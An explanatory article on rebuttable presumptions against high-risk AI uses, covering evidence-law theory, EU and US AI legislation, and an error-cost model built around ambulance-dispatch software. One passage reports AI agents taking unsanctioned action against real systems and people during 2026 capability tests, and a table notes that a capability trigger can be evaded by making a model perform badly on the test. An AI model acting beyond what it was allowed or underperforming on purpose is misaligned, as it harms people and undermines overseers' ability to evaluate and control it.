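# Rebuttable presumptions against high-risk AI uses

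## What a rebuttable presumption is

A rebuttable presumption against an AI use is a legal rule that forbids a listed use of AI until evidence of a set strength shows that the use is acceptably safe. The company that wants to build or run the system must supply the evidence. Courts have long used presumptions to decide what to assume when nobody has proved a point either way, and drug and pesticide regulators use similar rules. For AI, the idea is still mostly a proposal. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane (2026) proposes that by default AI should not be used in decisions that carry a significant possibility of harm to people, and that those who create or use a system should have to justify any exception. Other scholars have proposed a similar rule called "unlawfulness by default".

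Suppose a company has built software that answers emergency calls and decides, without a human dispatcher, who gets the next ambulance. If a legislature bans this use, the company can only lobby for a change in the law. A successful trial of the software would not help it, so it has little reason to run one.

A permissive default allows a use until someone else proves harm. Under this rule, the company can sell the software on the day it is finished, after as much or as little testing as it likes. If a caller dies, the family or a regulator has to discover that the software ranked the call too low and then prove it, largely from the company's records.

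A presumption against use also keeps the software off the market at first, but it gives the company a reason to pay for a trial. The company has to state what the system is for and where it will run, gather evidence about that use, and present it to a decision-maker. If the decision-maker is still in doubt after reviewing it, human dispatchers continue to do the work.

When the software is finished, nobody knows how many calls it will misjudge, and the three rules differ mainly in who bears the consequences of that uncertainty. Rane would place that burden on the creators because they are generally the only people with enough access to investigate, and they currently have little incentive to. The drawback is that if the software is better than a tired dispatcher at four in the morning, some callers lose out during the delay while the company gathers its proof.

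### The parts of a presumption

A rebuttable presumption has a basic fact, a presumed conclusion and something that can displace the conclusion. For example, if a party proves the basic fact that someone posted a correctly addressed letter, the court concludes that the letter arrived unless the addressee brings evidence that it did not.

In a presumption against use, the basic fact is the trigger that brings a system under the rule, such as its purpose, its capability or the computing power used to train it. The presumed conclusion is that the use is not acceptably safe, so the law forbids it. Rebuttal is evidence that meets the required standard and lifts the presumption for a specified system and use. The applicant is whoever tries to rebut the presumption, either the developer who built the system or the deployer who wants to use it.

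The ambulance software's purpose would trigger the presumption. A successful rebuttal would cover only this version in this kind of dispatch centre, not next year's version or a hospital's use of the same model to sort its waiting room. The applicant might set out its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The decision-maker could also grant conditional permission, limited by scale, users, supervision or time, while more evidence comes in. For example, it could allow the software in one district for six months, with a dispatcher watching every call.

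American courts have struggled with how closely the basic fact must point to the conclusion. The drafters' notes to *Rule 301* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs presumptions in federal civil cases, describe two railway cases. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi statute that treated an injury from a running train as initial proof of the railway's negligence. The Court saw a rational connection between the two, and the railway only had to produce some evidence in reply. In 1929 the Court struck down a Georgia statute that made the railway prove its own care after a collision at a crossing, reasoning that a collision by itself does not suggest that anyone was negligent.

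The drafters found the pair confusing and doubted that a later court would repeat the Georgia result. They also noted that Georgia could have avoided the logical problem by making the railway liable for injuries by train and letting it prove, as a defence, that it had not been negligent. A legislature regulating AI could likewise put the burden on the applicant as a matter of policy, because the applicant knows the most about the system and gains the most from it. The legislature would not have to believe that most systems with the trigger are dangerous, although a trigger with no visible relation to danger would be harder to defend.

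### Producing evidence and persuading

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider the question. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party bearing it loses if doubt remains. The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. If a reviewer concludes that the ambulance software is slightly more likely to be safe than not, an applicant with the burden of persuasion wins under a "more likely than not" standard but loses under a "clear and convincing" one.

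The burden of persuasion in a lawsuit usually falls on the plaintiff, whom *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume* describes as "disturbing the natural order of things". A presumption changes the burdens between the parties, and lawyers have disagreed for about a century over how much.

James Bradley Thayer, an American evidence scholar of the 1890s, gave his name to the view that a presumption shifts only the burden of production. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory because the presumption vanishes once the other side produces evidence that could support the opposite finding, whether or not anyone believes that evidence. *Thayer or "Bursting Bubble" Approach* (2017) explains that the case then proceeds as if there had never been a presumption. Edmund Morgan, writing mainly in the 1930s, thought this gave presumptions far too little effect. In his view, the burden of persuasion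 shifts as well, so the other side has to persuade the factfinder that the presumed fact is untrue.

Thayer's and Morgan's views can lead to different decisions about the ambulance software. Suppose the company files one study, by its own engineers, in which the software agreed with experienced dispatchers on a set of recorded calls. The reviewer finds the study weak because the engineers chose the calls, all from a single quiet county. On Thayer's view, the study could support a finding of safety, so the presumption disappears and anyone who objects must now prove the software unsafe. The company has obtained the permissive default by filing one document. On Morgan's view, the reviewer weighs the study, remains unsure and refuses approval.

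The Supreme Court applied a presumption of Morgan's kind in a 1959 insurance case. North Dakota law presumed that a death was accidental, so the insurer of a man who had died of a gunshot wound could avoid paying only by proving suicide.

The history of Rule 301 is a reason not to draft a presumption in a hurry. The Supreme Court's draft, which it sent to Congress, followed Morgan. The House committee thought the bursting bubble too weak and Morgan's rule too strong, so it kept the presumption in the case as evidence for the jury to weigh. The Senate committee objected that presumptions are ways of dealing with evidence, not evidence themselves, and noted that California had dropped a similar rule after "93 troublesome years". Congress adopted the Senate's position, and since 1975 a presumption in a federal civil case has shifted the burden of production but not the burden of persuasion,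 "unless a federal statute or these rules provide otherwise".

Courts and commentators read the result as essentially Thayer's view, according to the treatise chapter *Federal Rule 301*. Evidence rebuts the presumption if a reasonable jury could find from it that the presumed fact is untrue. Even after a presumption is rebutted, the judge may still tell jurors that they may infer the presumed fact from the basic one. Minnesota's rule, set out in the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings*, avoids the argument by expressly stating that a presumption does not shift the risk of failing to persuade.

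So a federal legislator who writes only "presumed unsafe" has probably written the weak version for American civil trials. Rule 301 does not govern an agency that rules on applications, which would follow its own statute, but if that statute did not specify the presumption's effect, the applicant's lawyers could make the same argument. A presumption against use needs Morgan's effect to work, so the text has to give the applicant the burden of persuasion and name the standard of proof. Rane's proposal would need this change before it was enacted, because it makes creators responsible for "giving us reasons to rebut this presumption", which a lawyer could read as a burden of either production or persuasion.

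### Rules that resemble it

Several other legal devices restrict a technology or allow it on conditions. They differ in their defaults and in what can change those defaults.

| Rule | Starting position | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive presumption | The law forbids the use | Only a new law; no evidence can lift it, so it works as a ban |
| Moratorium | The law forbids the use for now | A date or event arrives, or the legislature acts |
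| Presumption against use | The law forbids the use | The applicant's evidence meets the standard |
| Permissive default | The law allows the use | Someone else proves harm |
| Safe harbour | The law allows the use but imposes duties | A company that meets listed conditions counts as having met those duties |

A moratorium is the easiest to confuse with a presumption, since both block a use for now. But a two-year moratorium on ambulance software would end after two years whether or not a developer had tested its system. Rane compares the proposed presumption to the "unacceptable risk" category in the European Union's AI Act. The two are alike only in that both start from prohibition. The Act's category is a list of prohibited practices, and good test results do not generally make a listed practice permissible.

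The table omits licences because a licence is a form of permission, not a rule for deciding doubtful cases, and a legislature can combine it with almost any such rule. If the authority must issue the licence unless it finds a ground for refusal, doubt favours the applicant. If it may issue the licence only once the applicant has convinced it, the scheme is a presumption against use, and the licence records that the applicant has rebutted the presumption.

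### Presumptions that work after harm

AI law already contains rebuttable presumptions, some of which help injured people in court. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products and counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The directive originally said "after 9 December"; the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) sets out the correction.

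Imagine that the ambulance software is in service in a European city and a caller dies after it ranks the call as minor. The family starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The court must presume the defect in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has a duty to disclose;
- the family shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage;
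- the family shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

Once the family has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If the family still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure because of technical complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the family shows that what it alleges is likely. The company has "the right to rebut" each of these presumptions, but the article that grants this right sets no standard for doing so.

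The reasoning is close to Rane's. The directive bases its presumptions on the fact that manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person", as quoted in the National Law Review. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* traces the technique to a 2017 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice let national courts presume defect and causation in vaccine cases without scientific consensus. Unlike a presumption against use, these presumptions apply only once the software is running and someone has been injured or killed. The prospect of paying damages may make a developer careful beforehand, but nothing obliges it to show anyone its evidence before launch.

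The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have gone further by adding presumptions for claims based on fault, covering any type of damage and any type of victim. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as "the least interventionist tool" and stressed that it was not reversing the burden of proof. It feared that a reversal would slow the uptake of AI, and businesses had warned it against a complete shift. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

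The Product Liability Directive compensates only for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, so a person whom a hiring system wrongly turns down has no claim under it. Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, address that kind of harm in American law by proposing that judges presume malfunction when an advanced AI system is opaque and makes consequential decisions about individuals. To rebut the presumption, the developer or vendor would have to explain how the system reached its decisions. Hiller and Sewell apply the idea to a current employment case about alleged disparate impact, meaning that a practice neutral on its face falls more heavily on a protected group. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly suggests that courts adapt the existing malfunction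 doctrine for defective products to negligence cases involving foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most current AI products.

Hiller and Sewell's conditions would work well as the trigger for a presumption against use. The vendor would then have to give its explanation before the system was used on any job applicant, without anyone having to sue for it.

### A presumption in the developer's favour

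Presumptions can also protect the company, as the EU AI Act's presumption of conformity does for systems built to official technical standards. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. If a company had complied with the bill's duties, such as documentation and impact assessments, and with the attorney general's rules (the basic fact), the law presumed that it had used reasonable care (the presumed conclusion). The attorney general then had to show that the company had not used reasonable care despite complying, so doubt favoured the company, whereas a presumption against use does the reverse.

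The same Act also contained a safe harbour and an affirmative defence. Under the safe harbour, banks counted as "in full compliance" if a regulator examined them under AI rules at least as strict as the Act's. A company had the affirmative defence if it found its own violation, for instance through adversarial testing, cured it, and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. The Act expressly required the company to show that it qualified for this defence. It left the requirements for the presumption of reasonable care to rules that the attorney general might make.

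None of it took effect. Colorado's governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), and companies must comply starting 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), relies on notices to consumers, record-keeping and human review of adverse decisions. It drops the duty of care (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*), and without that duty a presumption of reasonable care has no purpose.

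A different presumption has since appeared in the attorney general's draft rules of October 2026. It concerns "material influence", the test of whether an automated tool affects a decision enough for the new law to cover it. The US Chamber of Commerce wants this presumption narrowed, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The dispute is about which tools the law covers, not whether those tools are safe.

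## Choosing between a ban, a presumption and free use

A legislature regulating the ambulance software could mistakenly let an unsafe system take calls or keep a safe one out of service. A ban rules out the first mistake, and free use rules out the second. A presumption against use leaves some risk of both, but it can do better than either if the evidence required to rebut it separates safe systems from unsafe ones.

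### Counting the cost of errors

Let p be the chance that a system of the listed kind is unsafe. Let H be the loss if the law allows an unsafe system, and B the benefit lost if the law blocks a safe one. Both are measured against the present arrangement, in which human dispatchers rank the calls. A ban keeps that arrangement, so its value is zero. Free use brings the benefit B with probability 1 − p and the loss H with probability p, so its expected value is:

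(1 − p)B − pH

This is positive only if p is below B/(B + H). Without further evidence, the legislature should allow the use if p is below that threshold and block it if p is above.

Suppose B is 10 and H is 90, in millions of dollars or any other common unit. The threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 0.1. Suppose also that legislators put the chance that the software is unsafe at 0.3. A ban then yields 0 and free use yields (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 90) = −20, so the ban is better even though the software is probably safe.

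Suppose 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe systems pass a test, and the law allows only systems that pass it. The safe systems that pass contribute 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 = 6.65, and the unsafe ones that pass subtract 0.3 × 0.10 × 90 = 2.70. The presumption therefore yields 3.95, before the cost of testing.

If 25% of unsafe systems pass, the loss from them rises to 6.75 and the total falls to −0.10, so the gain disappears. Passing the first test lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 30% to about 4%, well under the threshold. Passing the weaker test lowers it to slightly more than 10%, so a careful decision-maker would refuse even the systems that passed. The company's study of hand-picked calls is probably a weak test too, because a dangerous system could also do well on it.

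### When a presumption does best

The table keeps B, H and the better test as they were and changes only the chance that the system is unsafe. It leaves out the cost of testing.

| Chance that the system is unsafe | Ban | Free use | Presumption against use | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 9.50 | 9.41 | Free use |
| 2% | 0 | 8.00 | 9.13 | Presumption |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 7.65 | Presumption |
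| 30% | 0 | −20 | 3.95 | Presumption |
| 60% | 0 | −50 | −1.60 | Ban |

A presumption is better than a ban when the benefit from the safe systems that pass is greater than the harm from the unsafe ones that wrongly pass, plus the cost of testing. It is better than free use when the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit lost from the safe systems it wrongly rejects, plus the cost of testing. With these figures, and if testing costs nothing, a presumption is the best of the three rules when the chance that a system is unsafe is between about 0.6% and 51%. If testing costs 1 unit per system, the range narrows to between about 2% and 46%.

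So legislators can choose without a precise estimate of the danger, which they will rarely have, but they need to know how good the test is. With the weaker test, the top of the range drops from 51% to just under 30%. Measuring how many unsafe systems pass a test requires a collection of systems already known to be unsafe, which may not exist for a new use of AI.

The model also treats p as fixed, although a presumption probably lowers it. A developer who suspects its system would fail has little reason to pay for a trial, so the systems that reach the decision-maker should be safer than those that would reach the market under free use.

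The arithmetic would also hold if a government laboratory tested every system at public expense and bore the burden of showing which ones are dangerous. The case for putting the burden on developers rests on three further premises: they hold the information, they profit from the system, and some of the harm is irreversible.

### The developer knows more

*From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) introduced the phrase "unlawfulness by default". Under its scheme, a developer would first assess the risk of its own system and certify the result. If the risk was high, the developer would have to apply to a strict regulator, such as a data protection agency, and prove that the system was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair, inaccurate or illegitimate in its purposes. The published version, *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023),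 presents this as a licence. Malgieri and Pasquale point out that developers often have far more resources than the authorities that supervise them, and that only a small share of abuses come to light because outsiders cannot see how the systems work.

The best-known legal statement of the information premise comes from a dispute over nuclear tests. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice (1995) to reopen an old case because France was testing bombs underground at Mururoa, a Pacific atoll. The court refused by 12 votes to 3 because the earlier judgment had concerned tests in the atmosphere. Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented, writing that in such a dispute the evidence may "largely be in the hands of the party causing or threatening the damage". France had allowed only three limited scientific investigations at Mururoa and none at the nearby atoll where it had set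 off the larger explosions.

Weeramantry relied on the precautionary principle, which usually holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage. His dissent added that once a complainant has shown that a danger is reasonably possible, whoever claims that the activity is safe must prove it. This is close to a presumption against use. A proper environmental assessment confirming that the tests were safe would have defeated New Zealand's alternative claim, that France could not lawfully test without first carrying one out.

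Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply Weeramantry's reasoning to AI. They find it logical to move the burden to developers, who should understand the threat from their products before selling them. But this reading of the precautionary principle is weak as law. Weeramantry called it well established, yet he left the burden on New Zealand when he decided the point. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the Court said that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues accept that the stronger reading lacks sufficient international support. Legislatures are free to adopt that reading, but international law does not require them to.

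The main objection to the information premise is that the developer also lacks this information before launch. Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, popularised the term "permissionless innovation" for the view that the law should allow experiments with new technology by default and deal with problems as they appear. On this view, people learn what a technology is good and bad for mostly by using it. Barkley and Chinault take a similar position in *Right to Compute Explained*, for the Abundance Institute, an American advocacy group. They stress uses that no regulator could foresee, and give the example of a Japanese bakery owner whose solution to a checkout problem ended up helping cancer patients.

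This is a strong argument against a broad presumption. A bakery could not have applied for permission to help cancer patients, because it did not know that it would help them. The argument is much weaker for ambulance dispatch, where the company would be experimenting on callers who have not agreed to it. It can first learn a lot from recorded calls, and then from live calls with a dispatcher watching. The company may not know how safe its software is, but it can find out more cheaply than anyone else, which is enough for the premise to hold.

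The objection does rule out one version of the rule. Druzin and colleagues would keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects are "fully understood". No developer of a large model could meet that standard today, so the presumption would work as a ban on safe and unsafe products alike. The standard of proof must therefore require less than complete understanding.

### The developer profits

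A developer that launches an unsafe system keeps its revenue and pays for only part of the damage. Suppose the ambulance company would earn 3 from a safe system and lose 5, in damages and lost customers, from an unsafe one. If the chance that the system is unsafe is 0.3, the company's expected gain from launching is 0.6, while the public's expected loss is 20. Malgieri and Pasquale doubt that fines can close this gap, because companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business. Requiring proof of safety before launch at least makes the company pay to find out whether its system is safe before it earns anything.

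Others have applied this reasoning to the most capable models. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the advocacy groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wrote to leading members of Congress in support of federal licences. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* asked that no advanced system reach the public unless its developer could show that it was safe and that its potential benefits outweighed its risks. The second condition requires the developer to prove B as well as p. The developer is a poor source of evidence on B, since it has a strong incentive to exaggerate its product's benefits.

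The objection is that a burden meant for rich companies may benefit them, because the cost of a trial is largely fixed. If a trial costs $2 million, a company with 200 customers can recover the money by charging each one $10,000, while a company with four customers has to charge each one $500,000. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argues that compliance costs can turn regulation into "de facto bans" whatever the legislature intended. Barkley and Chinault say that Colorado's original AI Act would have covered small businesses that merely used software to complete tasks. Malgieri and Pasquale count it in favour of licences that some leading AI developers are asking for them. A critic could take this as a sign that those companies expect a licence to keep smaller rivals out.

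Malgieri and Pasquale reply that the law could begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices, for example by requiring proof of fairness and accuracy once a system affects more than a million people. But they acknowledge that a start-up that scores students, or sorts people by their biometric data, can do serious harm with few staff and little revenue, so they would rather lighten small companies' duties than exempt them.

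For the ambulance software, even giving small companies lighter duties would be hard to defend, because a caller ranked too low is harmed just as much when the company is small. Making the proof cheaper would make more sense than accepting weaker proof. A government could provide a shared set of recorded calls for testing, or let a small company start with conditional permission in one district. Neither would fully remove the advantage of large companies. Where a use's main harm is modest and competition benefits consumers a lot, that remaining advantage is a good reason to prefer free use with liability afterwards.

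### Harm that nobody can undo

If a caller dies because of the ambulance software, a court can award the family money but cannot repair the loss. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that some wrongs from AI are too serious for compensation to remedy, so the law must act before they happen.

Malgieri and Pasquale also point out that a regulator who acts late can harm people who have come to depend on a product. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. They consider both decisions justified, but report that many users suffered emotional distress when they lost the service. By then the regulator could harm people either by leaving the product in place or by removing it. The harm from removal grows with the number of people who depend on the product, which undermines the usual defence of a permissive default, that the authorities can always step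 in later.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the classic reply in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the precautionary principle, taken strictly, "threatens to be paralyzing" because it forbids inaction as well as action. If the software would have reached a dying caller sooner than a tired dispatcher did, keeping it out of service also caused an irreversible death. The legislature therefore cannot decide by forbidding anything that might cause irreversible harm. It has to compare the two risks, as in the error-cost model, and irreversibility only increases the harm counted on each side.

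Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein still accepted precaution in some cases. Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle allows a large margin of safety where people face a possible catastrophe and cannot put a probability on it, provided that regulators choose the cheapest effective measures. The principle supports a presumption against AI uses that could kill very large numbers of people, but gives little support to one against software that sorts job applications.

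The people who lose from delay are hard to identify, since nobody knows which callers an unapproved system would have saved. Suppose the software would be useful for four years and the trial takes one of them, with benefits and harms building up evenly over time. In the main example, the value of the presumption falls from 3.95 to 2.96, but the presumption is still the best rule. If the system has only a 2% chance of being unsafe, the value falls from 9.13 to 6.85, and free use, at 8.00, becomes the better choice. Delay therefore matters most where legislators already think a use is probably safe. Allowing a supervised trial on live calls would recover some of the lost benefit.

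John McGinnis, an American law professor, opposed regulating AI now for existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. According to Druzin and colleagues, McGinnis believed that the benefits of AI are certain and the danger speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Castro and McLaughlin, writing for a technology think tank in 2019, also warned that precaution would slow growth and social progress.

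The case for waiting has weakened since then. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. These events are far less severe than extinction and do not supply a value for p, but they show that some of the danger has now been observed, and that testing revealed it.

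Of the three premises, the information premise is the strongest. It holds for almost any AI product whose developer can run a trial more cheaply than an outsider could. The profit premise explains why developers will not run enough trials on their own, but it must be weighed against the advantage to large firms. Irreversibility justifies acting before launch only where the harm is grave, and only after accounting for the drawbacks of delay.

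### Laws that put the burden on the state

Some American legislators have instead written a presumption in favour of use into law. Under the first such statute, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), a government action that restricts the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" and infringes rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The definition of computational resources covers almost any hardware or software, including machine learning. Government actions include a "condition, test, permit, or administrative practice", so a state licence for AI would have to meet the standard. ALEC, a group that writes model bills for state legislators, says that such a law "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government".

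Suppose a Montana agency wanted to bar private ambulance companies from using the ambulance software until its developer proved it safe. The agency would probably have to show that the restriction served an interest "of the highest order" and that no milder measure, such as an audit or liability for deaths, would be enough. The Act's examples of such interests include preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes. Protecting patients from untested software is not listed, but the list is open-ended and a court might well accept it. Where AI controls critical infrastructure, the Act requires the deployer to write a risk management policy, but only "after deploying the system".

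A right-to-compute law makes free use the default at every level of risk until the state can prove its case. That suits a home server or a spreadsheet, where the chance of serious harm is tiny. For a use with a 30% chance of being unsafe, it leaves the public with the error-cost model's expected loss of 20 unless the state can gather evidence that the developer holds. As Barkley and Chinault argue in response, existing law already punishes harmful conduct, but it does so only after the harm has occurred.

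Montana's Act also draws on free expression, which is a serious obstacle to AI licences in the United States. Malgieri and Pasquale compare a licence to a parade permit, which limits when and how people may march, whatever their message. They cite a 2021 Illinois ruling on Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The court applied only "intermediate scrutiny", a moderately demanding constitutional test, to the state's biometric privacy law. The Act sets a stricter test for Montana's agencies.

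These laws have had limited success so far. New Hampshire legislators sent their bill for further study, and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Ohio's bill (Ohio Legislature, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*) was still before a House committee in March 2026. Montana's Act binds only state and local government and does not override federal law, so Congress could still adopt a presumption against use that applied in Montana. A state legislature that wants such a presumption should first check whether the state has a right-to-compute law and, if so, write an express exception.

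### Uses that call for a ban

A presumption makes sense only if safety evidence could settle the dispute. For some uses, the objection would remain even if the system never made an error. A legislature can identify these uses by asking opponents whether a perfect test result would change their minds. If it would not, a presumption misleads the company into paying for a trial that cannot answer the objection, and the decision-maker has to treat a question of principle as one of accuracy.

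American credit law has worked this way for decades. Malgieri and Pasquale describe how the Equal Credit Opportunity Act stops lenders' scoring systems from using race, sex, marital status, religion or the receipt of public assistance. A lender who proved that marital status predicts default would still not be allowed to use it. Likewise, some supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons hold that no machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

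The same technology may be licensed for one use and refused for another. Malgieri and Pasquale would consider licensing facial recognition to search for known terrorists, but would refuse it for ticketing speeding drivers or finding benefit fraud. Better accuracy would not change the refusal, because the objection is that mass identification is out of proportion to the offence. They also discuss research which found that tiny tremors in how people move a computer mouse can indicate Parkinson's disease. A healthcare provider might get a licence to use this for early diagnosis. A company that wanted to discriminate against the people it identified would not, and more accurate predictions could allow it to do more harm.

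Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Bans on conduct such as producing sexual images of children need no exception for good test results. A presumption would add most to rules about dangerous capabilities, because the question there is whether the safeguards work, and evidence can help answer that.

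A legislature may also have to block a use because no available test is good enough, for example if a quarter of unsafe systems would pass. That reason lasts only until somebody develops a better test, so a moratorium with a review date, or a presumption that nobody can yet rebut, fits this case better than a permanent ban.

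## Choosing what the presumption covers: rules already in AI law

A legislature that chooses a presumption against use must then specify which systems it covers. The ambulance software is easy to specify because its purpose is the reason for concern. A large general-purpose model might help with emergency calls, school essays and the design of a virus, so it has no single purpose to list. For such models, lawmakers and developers have used other triggers: the model's capabilities, the amount of computation used to train it, or the harm it has already caused.

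| Trigger | Checking it | Evading it | Going out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed use | Fairly easy, from manuals, contracts and advertising | Describe the product as something else, or split it into parts | When a harmful use appears that nobody listed |
| Capability | Hard; officials need access to the model and skilled testers | Make the model do badly on the test | Slowly for a named danger, quickly for a benchmark score |
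| Training compute | Easy from the developer's records, hard from outside | Train more efficiently, or build on another company's model | Quickly, as the same ability takes less computation |
| Observed harm | Easy once someone reports an incident, though the cause may be in dispute | Keep poor records, or fail to report | Slowly, but it always comes too late for the first victims |

Observed harm comes late, so it works best as a reason to extend a list or reopen an approval. American pesticide regulators reopen approvals when evidence meets set risk criteria. The European Union extended its list of banned AI practices in this way in July 2026, after apps that make fake nude images of real people ("nudification" apps) had come into wide use.

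Existing AI law relies mainly on listed uses and training compute to decide what it covers. Most of its presumptions are that a system belongs to a risky category, which brings duties for the company. The company may still sell the system if it carries out those duties. These rules are therefore not presumptions against use, but they show how companies enter and leave a category.

### Listed uses in the EU AI Act

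Article 6 of the AI Act classifies two groups of AI systems as "high-risk". The first is AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and need an outside assessment. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as exam scoring, hiring and border control. The ambulance software is in the second group because Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatch.

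A developer, whom the Act calls a "provider", can escape the Annex III classification if its system poses no significant risk of harm. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement;
- prepare material for an assessment.

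Suppose the ambulance company also sells a tool that puts dispatchers' typed notes into a standard format. It could plausibly claim the first exception for that tool. It probably could not claim any exception for its main product, because a system that profiles people can never use them. Profiling means automatically evaluating aspects of a person, such as their health, using personal data. Ranking callers by their symptoms very likely counts as profiling.

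The provider decides whether an exception applies, and nobody has to approve its decision. It must write down its assessment before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to the authorities if they ask. An authority that suspects a mistake can investigate, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. In practice this is close to Thayer's bursting bubble, since the provider can shift the burden to someone else with one document it wrote itself. That may be tolerable when the presumption imposes duties, but not when it prohibits a use.

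*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, made these exceptions harder for outsiders to challenge. Providers that claim one must still register, but they no longer have to give a short summary of their grounds. A patients' group, for example, can look up which exception a company relied on but not why the company thought it applied.

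The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, would block some other ways of avoiding high-risk status. Human involvement does not remove that status, so the ambulance company could not avoid it by having a dispatcher click "approve" on each ranking. Selling one program that scores symptoms and another that turns the scores into a queue would not work either, because the two would count as a single system.

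Under the guidelines, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which leaves a gap. A dispatcher might start asking an ordinary chatbot which caller is sicker, although its developer never offered it for that. The Act treats whoever converts a system to a high-risk use as its new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, the original developer must then hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service can thus excuse the company that knows most about the model, which is the company that would be responsible under the information premise. A presumption against use should also cover uses that the developer can foresee, whatever its terms allow.

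The Omnibus handled labels better in the rules for products. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that adjusts the screen brightness on a surgical robot would not count. But if software smooths the robot's arm movements for the surgeon's comfort and a fault could injure the patient, it would still be a safety component, however the manufacturer described it.

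None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, delays of 16 and 12 months according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. The legislators cited late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. A system on the market before the relevant date, including new copies of the same model, stays exempt until its design changes significantly. If the ambulance company sold one copy in November 2027, it could keep selling the unchanged version to private ambulance firms indefinitely. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

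Exempting existing products is common in product law, but it would be a serious flaw in a presumption against use. It would reward companies for launching before they had finished testing and discourage them from improving a system afterwards. A better rule would give companies a fixed period to rebut the presumption for their existing systems or withdraw them from the market.

Once the duties apply, the ambulance company will have to manage risks, check its data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. It will then assess its own compliance, and no one outside the company will have to be satisfied that the software is safe before it is used. The European Union notes in the amending law that, among the Annex III uses, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems.

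### High-impact uses in the US government

The United States has its own list for federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It also lists purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, assessing the risk that individuals pose to law enforcement, and deciding who receives federal benefits.

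The agency that wants to use the system can override the presumption, but only by determining in writing, with its chief AI officer involved, that the particular use does not meet the definition. So a veterans' hospital that wanted to use triage software would ask its own department to agree that the software was not high-impact. The officials who decide may be careful, but they work for the organisation that wants the software to work.

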